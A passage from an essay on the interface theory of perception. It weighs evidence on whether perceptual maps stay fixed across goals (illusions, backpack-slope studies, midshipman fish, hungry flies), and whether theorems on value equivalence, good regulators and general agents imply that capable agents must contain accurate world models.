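If goals recombine familiar sub-problems, a fitness-tuned lineage may not lag behind for as long as the sparrow example suggests. A wholly new sub-problem is harder, because evolving to detect objects on the left and right would not prepare a circuit to judge their size.

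### When the world becomes more complicated

Surroundings can also change by acquiring more kinds of things, such as new predators, foods and diseases. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2017) shows that this often doesn't select for richer perception.

They use rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable. The world has *N* equally likely states. Mistaking one state for another carries a penalty, which Marzen and DeDeo draw at random for each pair. It may be terrible to mistake a tiger for a bush but almost harmless to mistake a tiger for a lion. The *rate* is the amount of information, in bits, that percepts carry about the world. An organism wants to keep down both its average penalty, *D*, and the energy it spends on information. Its total cost is

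D + rate/β,

where β measures how efficiently it processes information.

The results depend on the smallest penalty for any mistake, which Marzen and DeDeo call the minimal confound. If an organism can tolerate an average penalty above this level, the information it needs approaches a fixed limit as the number of states in the world grows. This is because a world with more states also has more states that can be mistaken for each other with little penalty. If penalties follow an exponential distribution, in which small penalties are the most common, and the organism tolerates 1 per cent of the average penalty for random guessing, it never needs more than 6.6 bits, equivalent to about a hundred percepts, even in a world with billions of states. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to using a search engine. As the web grows, people don't need more keywords to find a useful page, because the number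 of useful pages grows too.

An organism that must keep its average penalty below the minimal confound can't rely on harmless substitutes, because every mistake carries a larger penalty than the average it tolerates. The information it needs then grows with the logarithm of the number of states. For example, if it tolerates an average penalty of half the minimal confound, it needs at least about one extra bit each time the number of states quadruples.

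Over evolutionary time, organisms become more efficient at processing information, which lets them make finer distinctions. But if the world gains new states faster than organisms gain efficiency, very fine perception requires too many resources and selection favors coarser perception. Marzen and DeDeo expect organisms to end up close to the boundary, barely able to tell apart the things that are least harmful to confuse, which they call poised perception. More efficient organisms still have an advantage, but organisms in such a world "compete on efficiency, rather than richness of internal representations".

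They suggest looking for this in mimicry. Some harmless prey avoid attack by resembling a toxic species. If predators are poised in this way, a mimic needs to resemble its model only about as closely as one toxic species resembles another. Mimicry should therefore be less accurate where there are many equally toxic species, since predators there have little reason to tell them apart.

This result seems to favour the interface theory, because the organism groups states by the harm of confusing them rather than by their physical similarity. But the penalties are random, so the model's world has no order for perception to preserve. Marzen and DeDeo also consider a continuous quantity, with errors penalised by their square. In that case, a more complex environment always requires the organism to take in more information. If the range of the quantity doubles, the organism needs one more bit to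 keep the same accuracy. Salinity and stick thickness are more like this quantity than like a collection of unrelated predators.

The model also allows perception to adapt within an organism's lifetime, which Berke and colleagues rule out. In an earlier version of the paper, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) suggest that organisms could find the best perceptual map that quickly, while the efficiency of their nervous systems evolves much more slowly. They also found that in a large world, the amount of information an organism needs is almost the same for any set of penalties drawn from the same distribution. If its goals changed, it would need different distinctions but about as many of them, so an organism that could refit its perceptual map would need no extra capacity.

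If the organism's map has to stay fixed when its goal changes, it can safely confuse far fewer states. In a world of a thousand states with the exponential penalties above, each state has about ten others that the organism can safely confuse with it under one goal. Under two unrelated goals, confusing two states has to be harmless for both goals. Only about one state in ten would have even one other state that meets this condition, so a shared map would have to keep nearly all the states apart.

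## Do real perceptual systems stay fixed when goals change?

A person who could see sticks differently for each purpose would need only two percepts, one for sticks that suited the current purpose and one for all the others. They would always find the right stick, even though, when they needed a splint, twigs that were too small would look the same as clubs that were too large.

The argument from many goals therefore works only if the perceptual map stays fixed, though the readout can change. Berke and colleagues base this premise on *cognitive impenetrability*, the claim that goals and beliefs don't alter how people perceive a stimulus, apart from directing their attention. They accept that this claim is very controversial and make their conclusion conditional on it.

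### Illusions and heavy backpacks

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. The part of the visual system that works out the lengths evidently can't use what the person knows. This is good evidence that beliefs don't alter perception, but the argument from many goals depends on goals not altering it either.

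Many psychologists think perception changes with people's goals. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of desires, moods, abilities or language on what people see. The idea goes back at least to 1947, when Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated the coins' size more than rich children did. Later researchers could reproduce the effect of value only when people judged the sizes from memory.

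The best-known recent example is *Visual–motor recalibration in geographical slant perception* (Bhalla and Proffitt, 1999), which reported four experiments in which hills looked steeper to people who were wearing a heavy backpack, tired, unfit, or elderly or in declining health. None of these conditions affected visually guided actions, such as tilting a board by hand to match the slope. If the hills really did look steeper, people's perception would reflect how hard the climb would be for them, as an interface might.

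Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, suspected that participants had guessed the purpose of the backpack, so they falsely told some of them that it held monitoring equipment. These participants judged the slope to be no steeper than people without a backpack did. The highest estimates came from participants who were not told this, guessed that the backpack was meant to affect their judgement and thought that it had. Durgin and colleagues conclude that the social situation, not the weight of the backpack, changes what people report.

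People overestimate slopes even without a backpack. In Stefanucci, Proffitt and colleagues' *Skating down a steeper slope* (2008), participants stood on a skateboard or a box at the top of a 7-degree path and judged its slope to be about 25 degrees. A perceptual map can therefore be fixed and still be far from accurate. It could still preserve order if steeper hills always looked steeper.

Firestone and Scholl tested some of the other effects in setups where a real perceptual distortion would cancel itself out. An eye defect that stretched everything El Greco saw can't explain why he painted elongated figures, though art historians once considered the idea. The defect would have stretched his canvas as well, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. The same logic applies to a report that a room looks darker to people who have been thinking about their own unethical acts. Participants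 in the original experiment rated the room's brightness with a number, but Firestone and Scholl had participants pick a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should disappear. It didn't, so it must have come from something other than how the room looked.

Some apparent changes in perception turn out to be changes in judgement. People who have just thrown a heavy ball at a target give larger estimates of its distance. In a follow-up experiment, this happened when people were asked how far away the target felt, taking everything into account, but not when they were asked how far away it looked.

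These tests are convincing for the effects they cover, but those effects come from only a small share of the 175 papers. Firestone and Scholl infer that the rest have similar faults. They also suggest a test that anyone can do at home. If valuable things looked closer, a $20 bill should look closer than a $1 bill beside it.

### Why selection might keep goals out of perception

In *The Integrity of Vision* (2020), the psychologist Alan Gilchrist compares perception to a free press. A government might gain by distorting the news, but then "the well is poisoned" for everyone else who relies on it. Berke and colleagues make a similar point about the backpack. If a heavy load made hills look steeper, the distortion might save people from tiring climbs, but during a flood it could make a hill seem safer than it was.

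This is a plausible reason for perception to be impenetrable, but it is close to the argument from many goals. It also doesn't rule out a system that corrects itself in time. If the hill looked normal again as soon as the flood began, the earlier distortion would do no harm. Gilchrist's comparison is therefore most persuasive for goals that change faster than perception can.

*The Integrity of Motivated Vision* (Harber, Stefanucci and Stokes, 2021) defends the research that Gilchrist criticises. By its summary, he also thinks the studies' designs make the predictions obvious to participants, and that the research lacks a theory to explain its apparently contradictory results.

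### An impenetrable map can still change

In *The myth of pure perception*, Clore and Proffitt (2016) reply to Firestone and Scholl that several laboratories have produced results immune to their criticisms, and maintain that the perceived layout of a scene reflects how much energy the viewer has available. Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017) object to treating perception as independent of its context in *Perception, As You Make It*. Raftopoulos (2020) takes an intermediate position in *Précis of "Cognitive penetrability and the epistemic role of perception"*. He argues that early vision, the first stage of visual processing, is cognitively impenetrable, but that later stages draw on what the viewer knows.

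A more serious problem for the argument from many goals is that perception can be impenetrable in Firestone and Scholl's sense and still vary with goals. They exclude attention, because they think it mostly changes the input to perception, much as closing one's eyes does. For example, people can switch between the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, but they do it by attending to a different corner. Attention has the same effect whatever the reason for it, so Firestone and Scholl don't count this as a goal reaching into perception. (They allow that attention can sometimes affect perception in richer ways.)

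This is a reasonable way to study how the mind is organised, but the evolutionary argument depends on whether the same world state produces the same percept under every goal, regardless of whether a goal changes the processing or the input. Things that people attend to can look clearer, more detailed and even larger, so the percept sometimes does change with the goal. Someone looking for kindling might see fine differences among thin sticks and miss them among thick ones, then do the opposite when looking for a club. But this would only change which thicknesses the person can tell apart finely, and wouldn't make twigs look like clubs.

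*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner et al., 2023) comes closer to supporting interface theory. People who judged visual stimuli for rewards developed biases that increased their rewards but made their perception less accurate. An artificial agent that had to maximize its score on the same task developed the same biases. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that these biases arise well before people can think about what they see. Because the biases developed as people practised a rewarded task, they are better evidence that perception adapts to a lasting goal than that it switches from moment to moment.

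### Retuning by hormones and hunger

Other animals can change their perceptual maps at the sense organ. The plainfin midshipman is a fish that lives off the Pacific coast of North America. In the breeding season, males hum at night from nests under rocks, and females find them by the sound. The lowest frequency in the hum is about 100 Hz, but the higher harmonics often carry at least as much energy, and they travel farther in shallow water.

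*Adaptive hearing in the vocal plainfin midshipman fish* (Sisneros, 2009) reviews recordings from nerve fibres in females' inner ears. In summer, the median frequency to which the fibres respond best is twice as high as in winter, and the fibres follow tones from 120 to 400 Hz more accurately. Winter females given testosterone or oestradiol implants develop similar hearing. Breeding males also change, becoming about 2.5 times as sensitive as other males to sounds below 600 Hz, according to *Functional plasticity of the swim bladder as an acoustic organ for communication* (2023).

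The change affects only part of the ear. In *Reproductive-state dependent changes in inner ear gene expression in female plainfin midshipman*, Jasper, Hassan and colleagues (2026) explain that two of the ear's organs, the saccule and the utricle, detect fainter sounds in breeding females, while a third, the lagena, doesn't change. The saccule also gains hair cells, which turn vibrations into nerve signals, but the utricle doesn't. Jasper and colleagues measured the activity of 37 genes and found that more of them changed with the season in the saccule than in the other two organs.

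The midshipman's perceptual map therefore changes with its goals, but not in the way the interface theory predicts. In summer, its ear registers sound more precisely over a range of frequencies, and nothing suggests that it groups frequencies by payoff. A female could also use the extra detail to hear anything else that makes sounds in that range.

Hungry fruit flies are a better example for the interface theory. In *Starvation promotes concerted modulation of appetitive olfactory behavior via parallel neuromodulatory circuits*, Ko, Root and colleagues (2015) studied how flies respond to the smell of cider vinegar, which attracts them at moderate strengths. The vinegar activates several clusters of nerve endings in the fly's brain. One makes the fly approach, and another makes it less attracted to strong vinegar. The second cluster starts to respond at 20 per cent of the maximum vapour concentration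 in a fed fly, but only at 80 per cent in a starved one. Starvation also makes the approach cluster more sensitive to weak vinegar.

Hunger retunes a fly's sense of smell at the first connection after the smell receptors. Ko and colleagues gave single flies ten minutes to find a source of vinegar. Among starved flies, 23 per cent found it when the vinegar concentration was 0.5 per cent, and 60 per cent found it when the concentration was 25 per cent. The success rate fell steadily at higher concentrations. Fed flies did worse at every concentration. When the researchers blocked both of the chemical signals that cause the retuning, starved flies behaved like fed ones. Ko and colleagues think the retuning helps the fly find food at the risk of ignoring toxins.

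So at half the maximum concentration, a fed fly registers a warning that a starved fly in the same air doesn't. The two clusters also seem to represent how good or bad the smell is for the fly more than what is in the air. But hunger only changes how strong the vinegar must be before each cluster responds. It doesn't make very weak and very strong vinegar produce the same percept, as a folded map would.

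It is also unclear how selective this retuning is. In *The CCHamide 1 receptor modulates sensory perception and olfactory behavior* (2013), starved flies responded more strongly to every odour tested, including a repellent and a pheromone. Part of the effect may be that hungry flies smell everything more keenly.

### Separate channels for separate tasks

An organism could also use several maps at once, one for each kind of task. In *Two Visual Systems in the Frog* (1973), David Ingle described frogs that seem to do this. He removed one side of their optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, and the nerve fibres that had led there grew into the tectum on the other side. When prey appeared on the affected side, the frogs snapped at the mirror-image position. They still jumped round barriers correctly, because the fibres for that task went to a different part of the brain, which the operation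 had spared.

The rewired frogs registered where things were in two separate channels, and one could be completely wrong without affecting the other. This weakens Gilchrist's comparison with the press, since a distortion in one channel need not spread to the rest. It gives less support to the interface theory, because in a healthy frog both channels track where things are. A frog snapping at flies needs a different movement for each position. As in O'Connor's signalling game, a single task can favour an order-preserving map if it requires a different response to each state.

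Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed a similar division in humans, between vision for action and vision for recognising things. Their main evidence came from a patient, D.F., who had brain damage and couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, but could post a card through it at the correct angle. They also drew on experiments in which an illusion changed how large a disc looked but had little effect on how wide people opened their fingers to grasp it.

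The evidence from illusions has not held up well. Kopiske and colleagues (2016) tested 144 people in several laboratories and found that the illusion affected grasping about as much as it affected perceived size, once they allowed for differences between the two measures. The evidence from D.F. doesn't depend on illusions, but psychologists still disagree about how separate the two systems are in healthy people.

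People's reports of shape and depth can also change with the question. The Brains Blog's *Visual Space and the Perception / Cognition Divide* describes this inconsistency as a problem for theories on which vision builds a single representation of the three-dimensional world. Some alternatives treat vision as adapted for action rather than for knowledge of the surroundings. Inconsistent reports could come from several representations, but they could also come from different readouts of the same representation, which the argument from many goals allows.

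Even if humans have two channels, each has many tasks. Vision for action has to guide reaching, walking, catching and climbing, and vision for recognition has to identify food, tools, faces and much else. Having two channels roughly halves the number of tasks for each, which makes little difference when there are hundreds.

### What the brain keeps when the task switches

Brain recordings can show more directly what happens to a feature when a task makes it irrelevant. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante and colleagues trained monkeys to watch a cloud of coloured, moving dots and report either their colour or direction of movement, depending on a cue. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to select actions, carried information about both features whichever one the monkey was judging. The brain evidently hadn't filtered out the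 irrelevant feature before that stage, as one would expect from a fixed perceptual map with a flexible readout.

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch et al., 2022) found more compression. People looked at pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness. Only leafiness mattered in one context, and only branchiness in the other. Brain scans suggested that activity in some regions separated trees mainly by the feature that mattered at the time, and that these regions used a different pattern of activity for each task so that the two didn't interfere. Recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex showed a similar arrangement.

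The two results are compatible, because the brain can compress a feature without losing it. Both are mainly about regions that help make decisions. If compression happens only there, it is part of the readout and doesn't undermine the premise.

But a more recent study, *Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex* (Henderson, Serences and Rungratsameetaweemana, 2025), found that the task also affected activity in the visual cortex. People sorted the same set of shapes into categories under different rules. Activity in visual areas differed more between shapes on opposite sides of a category boundary when people were using that boundary to sort them. The effect was largest for shapes near the boundary, and people sorted the shapes better when this effect was present.

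This is some of the best evidence against a completely fixed map in humans, though it doesn't settle whether the shapes *looked* any different. Firestone and Scholl warn that visual areas also take part in imagery, memory and the processing of rewards, so signals reaching them from elsewhere in the brain don't necessarily alter perception. Attention to the boundary might also explain the effect. In any case, the rules exaggerated differences that the visual system already registered, and there is no sign in the study that they made very different shapes look the same.

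### How much switching can the argument survive?

The pair of tasks with peaks at resources 4 and 8 can show how well an organism would have to switch maps to do better than with a fixed one. It gets 17.6 on average with the map that best suits the current task, against about 16.5 with a fixed cut in the middle. But if it is still using the map for the other task, it gets only 13.8, even with the best use of that map.

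Switching is therefore better than the fixed cut only if the organism has the right map for at least about 70 per cent of its choices, or more if switching takes energy. A midshipman fish can easily manage this because its breeding season lasts months, and so can a fly because its hunger builds slowly. But someone who meets a predator while gathering firewood has to see sticks as weapons at once. If their perception took an hour to adjust, a fixed map would serve them better.

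Between changes, a map still has to serve all of the organism's current goals. A female midshipman fish, for example, uses the same ears to find a mate and to avoid predators. The argument depends on how many goals a map must serve before it can change, and retuning reduces that number but rarely to one.

Fast switching has a further limit, which is that the information has to come from somewhere. Someone who saw sticks in two ways for each of three purposes would still need eyes that could tell thin, middling and thick sticks apart. In general, suppose that an organism's map for goal *i* takes its input from a shared sensory stage *s*, so that

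pᵢ(w) = gᵢ(s(w)),

where *gᵢ* is the processing that changes with the goal. If any of the maps gives two world states different percepts, then *s* must give them different signals, since *gᵢ* can't separate what *s* has merged. The shared stage has to keep every distinction that any of the goals needs, just as a fixed perceptual map would.

The argument from many goals therefore still holds when the switching happens in the brain, but it applies to an earlier stage of perception. An organism can avoid the argument only by retuning the sense organ or the first connections after it, as midshipman fish and flies do, or by having separate sense organs for separate tasks. Human vision seems to change little at this level when goals shift from one moment to the next, apart from eye movements and pupil adjustments. Its early stages are probably the best example of a perceptual system that stays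 fixed when goals change, as the argument assumes.

An interface theorist could accept all this and still say that people *experience* an interface. The early stages of perception might keep the distinctions, while experience depends on a later stage where goals have more influence. The illusions and the failed backpack effects count against this, because they suggest that goals and beliefs have little effect on how things look, even at the stage people are aware of. The evidence on attention and learned rewards suggests there is some effect, though.

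## What must a general-purpose learner represent that a single-task learner need not?

Organisms in the evolutionary models inherit their perceptual maps and can't improve them. Machine learning researchers have asked how much an agent that does learn must know about its world to do many different things well.

Dalla Riva traces the idea behind his theory to Baxter (2000), who studied learners that share one internal representation among many related tasks. Such a learner can need fewer examples of each task than one that learns each task from scratch. For instance, someone who has learned to judge the thickness of sticks for kindling only has to learn which thicknesses make good clubs. This is a good reason to share a representation, but it doesn't show that a learner must have a shared representation, or that the representation must match the world. Several later results try to prove what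 a capable agent must contain.

### Models that only have to get the values right

Some reinforcement learners first learn a *model* of their environment, which gives the reward for each action and the probability of each state that might come next. Programmers usually try to make these probabilities as accurate as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a program with limited capacity should learn only what it will use for planning.

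A program of this kind plans with a *value function*, which gives each state a number for how much reward to expect from there on. To evaluate a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, it repeatedly updates the value of each state to

r + γ Σ p(s′)v(s′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount for later rewards, *p*(*s′*) is the probability that the next state is *s′*, and *v*(*s′*) is the value of that state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

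Suppose a frog jumps in the dark and lands in a fresh, brackish or salty pool with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the frog only lays eggs, and a brackish pool is worth 10 and the others nothing, a jump is worth 5 on average. Any model that gives the brackish pool a probability of 0.5 gets this right, even one in which salty pools don't exist. Now suppose the frog also hunts larvae, which make a fresh pool worth 8 and the others nothing. The model must also give the correct average for larvae, 1.6, so the fresh pool must have a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.3 for the salty pool, so only the true model gets both averages right.

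Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of acceptable models, and if enough of them differ sufficiently, only the true model remains. A third goal whose payoffs were a weighted sum of the payoffs for eggs and larvae would rule out no more models. An acceptable model can also be wrong about any action that none of the policies takes.

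If the program already knows the rewards, guaranteeing that only the true model is left takes as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent value functions as there are states. (The frog needed one fewer because probabilities add up to 1.) A world with a million states could therefore require about a million independent value functions, far more than the number of goals anyone would attribute to an animal. So the theorem supports the claim that more goals require more knowledge of the world, but it also shows that a fairly versatile agent could be far from needing a complete model.

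It also gives interface theorists a parallel to their fitness-tuned maps. When a program can't represent the true model, the model that best predicts what happens next may give the wrong values, even if another model the program can represent would give the right ones. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) similarly points out that conventional methods may model aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

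### Keeping information for a choice that comes later

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. As John Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), their proof shows only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. By this standard, a regulator that copied its input would count as a model.

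Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator information in two rounds. The regulator first gets some data about the system and stores part of what it has learned. Later, it receives more data that determine which "game" it has to play.

Suppose someone examines a stick by day and estimates the probability that it will burn. After dark, when they can no longer examine it, they find out how far they would have to carry it and decide whether to take it. If the distance is always the same, and carrying the stick is worthwhile only when it is more likely than not to burn, they only have to remember "yes" or "no". If there are nine possible distances, which require probabilities of at least 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on up to 90 per cent, they have to remember which of ten ranges the probability was in. If the distance could be anything, they have to remember the probability itself.

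Wentworth proves a general version of this result. The regulator must play every game optimally while storing as little information as possible. The set of games must also be rich enough that, for any two different probability distributions over the system's state, the best strategy differs in at least one game. Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the first round of data, though the regulator can encode them in any way.

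The stored information here corresponds to the percept in the argument from many goals, and the game corresponds to the current goal. Wentworth's condition is close to the one in Dalla Riva's theorem, but it depends on whether the best *choice* differs rather than whether the payoffs do, so an animal that should eat both kinds of berry could treat them as the same.

Wentworth's conditions are demanding, because an agent that was only nearly optimal could round off its probabilities, and few agents face every possible game. Without such conditions, whether an agent "has a model" can depend on how one describes it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having one. This result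 applies very widely, but it puts few limits on what is inside the agent.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough long-term goals must contain a model of its world. This limits the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations, much as Marr thought a fly could land without representing surfaces.

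The theorem is about an agent in a world with a finite number of states. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability of each result of each action never changes. The agent sees the current state exactly and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A world model here is an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another.

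The proof extracts this model by offering the agent carefully designed goals and watching its first move. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. A robot has to do one of two things:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

For small values of *k* the robot should press blue. The best choice switches to red when *k* reaches 7, because the probability of at most six openings is 0.35 and of at most seven is 0.62. Someone who watched only the buttons could take the halfway point between 6 and 7 and estimate that the door opens 65 per cent of the time. With a hundred pushes the switch would come at 70, and the estimate would be 69.5 per cent. The same method works for every action in every state.

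A less competent robot reveals less. If its chance of success is only guaranteed to be half the best possible, it might switch to red anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate could be anything from 55 to 75 per cent. In general, if *p* is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half and goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that does 90 per cent as well as possible, and 0.22 for one that does only 10 per cent as well. The second agent's maximum error would also fall to about 0.07 if its goals could have up to 901 sub-goals. Even an agent that usually fails at long-term goals therefore needs accurate knowledge to pursue them. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a small probability, and the agent may not need to know about them at all.

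The theorem gives no useful bound for goals with a single step. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can give one for *myopic* agents, which must succeed immediately after their first action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. Its choices are consistent with any probability of success, since all its actions might be equally likely to succeed.

This complicates the comparison with the argument from many goals. In a world of 20 states, a myopic agent could have more than a million different goals, one for each set of states, and still not need this kind of model. So in this theorem, the need for a model comes from the length of the goals at least as much as from their variety.

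However, the line between immediate and long-term goals is sharp partly because these goals are all-or-nothing. Suppose an animal can have six berries for certain or try for ten. To choose well, it has to know whether its chance of getting the ten is above 60 per cent. Someone could find out the chance more exactly by varying the certain amount, even though each choice involves only one step. Animals often have to weigh food against effort or danger, so they may need to know some of these probabilities even if they never plan ahead.

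Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. For the longest goals, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.155 when the agents had learned from 500 steps of experience, and 0.031 when they had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. Because these agents used an explicit model from the start, the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from choices alone, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

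### When the world changes and the goal doesn't

An agent with only one goal may also need to know a great deal about the world if it has to pursue that goal in many conditions. A falling barometer, for example, warns of a storm but doesn't cause it. A sailor who stays in harbour whenever the barometer is low will do well until someone tampers with it. To respond correctly to the tampering, the sailor has to know that forcing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm.

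In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about agents that have low regret under every shift in a large set. They model a *shift* in the environment as an intervention that changes the value of one or more variables, such as the barometer reading. An agent's *regret* is the difference between the best possible average payoff and its own. A *causal model* gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe and how those probabilities would change under an intervention.

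Their proof, like the one with the door, uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose sailing is 2 units better than staying in harbour if the weather is calm and 3 units worse if it is stormy. If someone forces the barometer low, the chance of a storm is still 20 per cent, so sailing is better by 1 unit on average. Now suppose someone makes a storm certain in some fraction of cases. The sailor should stop going out when this fraction passes a quarter, because a loss of 3 units a quarter of the time cancels an average gain of 1 unit the rest of the time.

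An observer who knew the payoffs and saw the sailor's choice change at a quarter could work back to the original 20 per cent. If the choice changed at the same point when someone forced the barometer *high*, the observer could conclude that the reading has no effect on storms. Richens and Everitt show that repeating this with other shifts can recover all the causal relations among the variables that affect the payoff. This works in almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, such as one where a variable changes how widely the payoffs vary but never their average.

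If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, and weak causal relations may be missing. The theorem also assumes that the agent makes one decision, that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and that the agent knows what has shifted. The last assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

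The payoff function stays the same, so this is similar to the argument about sparrows and shrinking worms, but more rigorous. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find the best policy for any other payoff function over the same variables. An agent with one goal in a sufficiently variable world would therefore acquire the information it needs for many other goals.

"Sufficiently variable" is a very strong condition, though. The agent has to cope with every mixture of shifts to every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, without any time to relearn. A real sparrow faces a tiny fraction of these shifts. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to need less complete causal knowledge, but they don't calculate how much less, and we would need to know that to apply the theorem to animals.

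Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to show that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with changed goals. An agent whose goals change has to know how each action affects what happens next. When two things vary together at the same moment, it doesn't have to know which causes the other, because its predictions are the same either way, but an agent whose environment is tampered with does have to know.

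### What the agent sees and what it can leave out

These results differ from the evolutionary simulations in what they assume about the agent:

| Result | What changes | What the agent observes | Limit on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berke and colleagues | The payoff function | One of two colours, and the current task | Two percepts |
| Wentworth | The game | Some data, then which game it is | As little memory as possible |
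| Richens and Everitt | The environment | Some of the variables, and what has shifted | None |
| Richens and colleagues | The goal | The exact state, and the current goal | None |

The last two results hold even if perception changes when goals or conditions do, because they concern everything the agent would do in all the situations they cover. An agent with separate machinery for each goal would still contain the information, spread among its parts. An interface theorist therefore can't avoid these theorems by supposing that percepts change with the goal.

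But the theorem about general agents can't show that an agent must perceive the world accurately, because it assumes that the agent already sees the exact state. The theorem is about knowing how one state leads to another. For example, a frog could tell every pool apart without knowing which one it would land in if it jumped.

The last two theorems also place no limit on the agent's capacity. Unlike Berke and colleagues' agents, an agent with unlimited capacity never has to group states, so the theorems give no reason to expect it to group similar ones.

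Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, removes some of the stricter assumptions. His agents may choose partly at random, need to do well only on average, and may see only part of their environment. He treats each test as a bet between two outcomes. If the odds are 75 to 25 and the agent's chance of winning is within 5 per cent of the best possible, it can back the less likely outcome at most 7.5 per cent of the time. If the odds are 51 to 49, it can toss a coin and still be within about 2 per cent of the best. So an agent that does well has to remember differences between past events that lead to clearly different odds, but it can forget those that barely change the odds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

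Nayebi explains that when an agent observes the world only partially, different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so the agent's success doesn't reveal which process is at work. The agent only has to track what helps it predict its future observations. A computer user who could predict what every icon would do might pass all of Nayebi's tests without knowing anything about the circuits. An interface theorist could therefore accept this result.

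These theorems also do not determine how the agent arranges its information. Nayebi proves that successful agents that keep no unnecessary distinctions must make the same decision-relevant distinctions, but they may encode them differently, provided each code can be converted into the other without loss. The frog with eleven scrambled tastes would do as well as any other, given a suitable readout, so none of the theorems shows that an agent's percepts must preserve the world's structure.

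Being able to assemble a model from an agent's choices may not show that the agent has one. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, with ten attempts at each action, the full method uses around 20,000 different goals. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

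Even on this weaker reading, the theorem implies that no agent, whatever its design, can be reliably good at a wide range of long-term goals unless its choices reflect how its world works. But finding out whether the agent stores that knowledge in an orderly way requires examining its internal states as well as its choices.

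## Do networks trained on many tasks recover the structure of their world?

A frog with eleven scrambled tastes is worse off than one with orderly tastes only when it has to learn how to respond to them. If a frog's eggs do well at salinities of 40 and 60, orderly tastes let it guess that 50 is good too, whereas a frog with scrambled tastes has to try 50 to find out.

The evolutionary models leave out learning, because their agents either inherit their responses or are given the best ones. Artificial neural networks have to learn their responses, and researchers can examine how the networks organize what they have learned.

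Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, explain why the arrangement matters using berries that are red or blue and round or long. Suppose a network has one unit that registers colour and another that registers shape. If it learns to tell blue berries from red ones using only round berries, the same rule works for long berries, because the colour unit responds in the same way to both shapes. Now suppose the network instead has a separate unit for each of the four kinds of berry. It can still tell all four apart, but what it learns from round berries doesn't carry over to long ones, because they activate different units.

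### How many tasks does it take?

Johnston and Fusi built a world with five hidden variables and gave a network a scrambled version of them, which kept all the information but spread it over nearly 200 dimensions. They trained the network on different numbers of yes-or-no tasks. Each task divided the five-dimensional world with a random flat boundary, so the answer usually depended on several variables.

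They then tested the layer just before the network's outputs. In one test, they trained a simple readout (a weighted sum of the units' activities) on a new yes-or-no task in one half of the world and tested it in the other half. In a stricter test, the readout had to predict the value of a hidden variable, again in the half it wasn't trained on. They scored this test by *r²*, which is 1 for perfect predictions.

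With one task, the layer collapsed to a single dimension that showed little except the answer, much like a fitness-tuned map. Structure appeared as they added tasks, and the number needed depended on the kind of task:

| Training tasks | Tasks needed for 90% correct on new yes-or-no tasks | Tasks needed for *r²* above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
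| Each task applies to only part of the world | 14 | 14 |
| Feedback on only one task per example | 11 | 14 |

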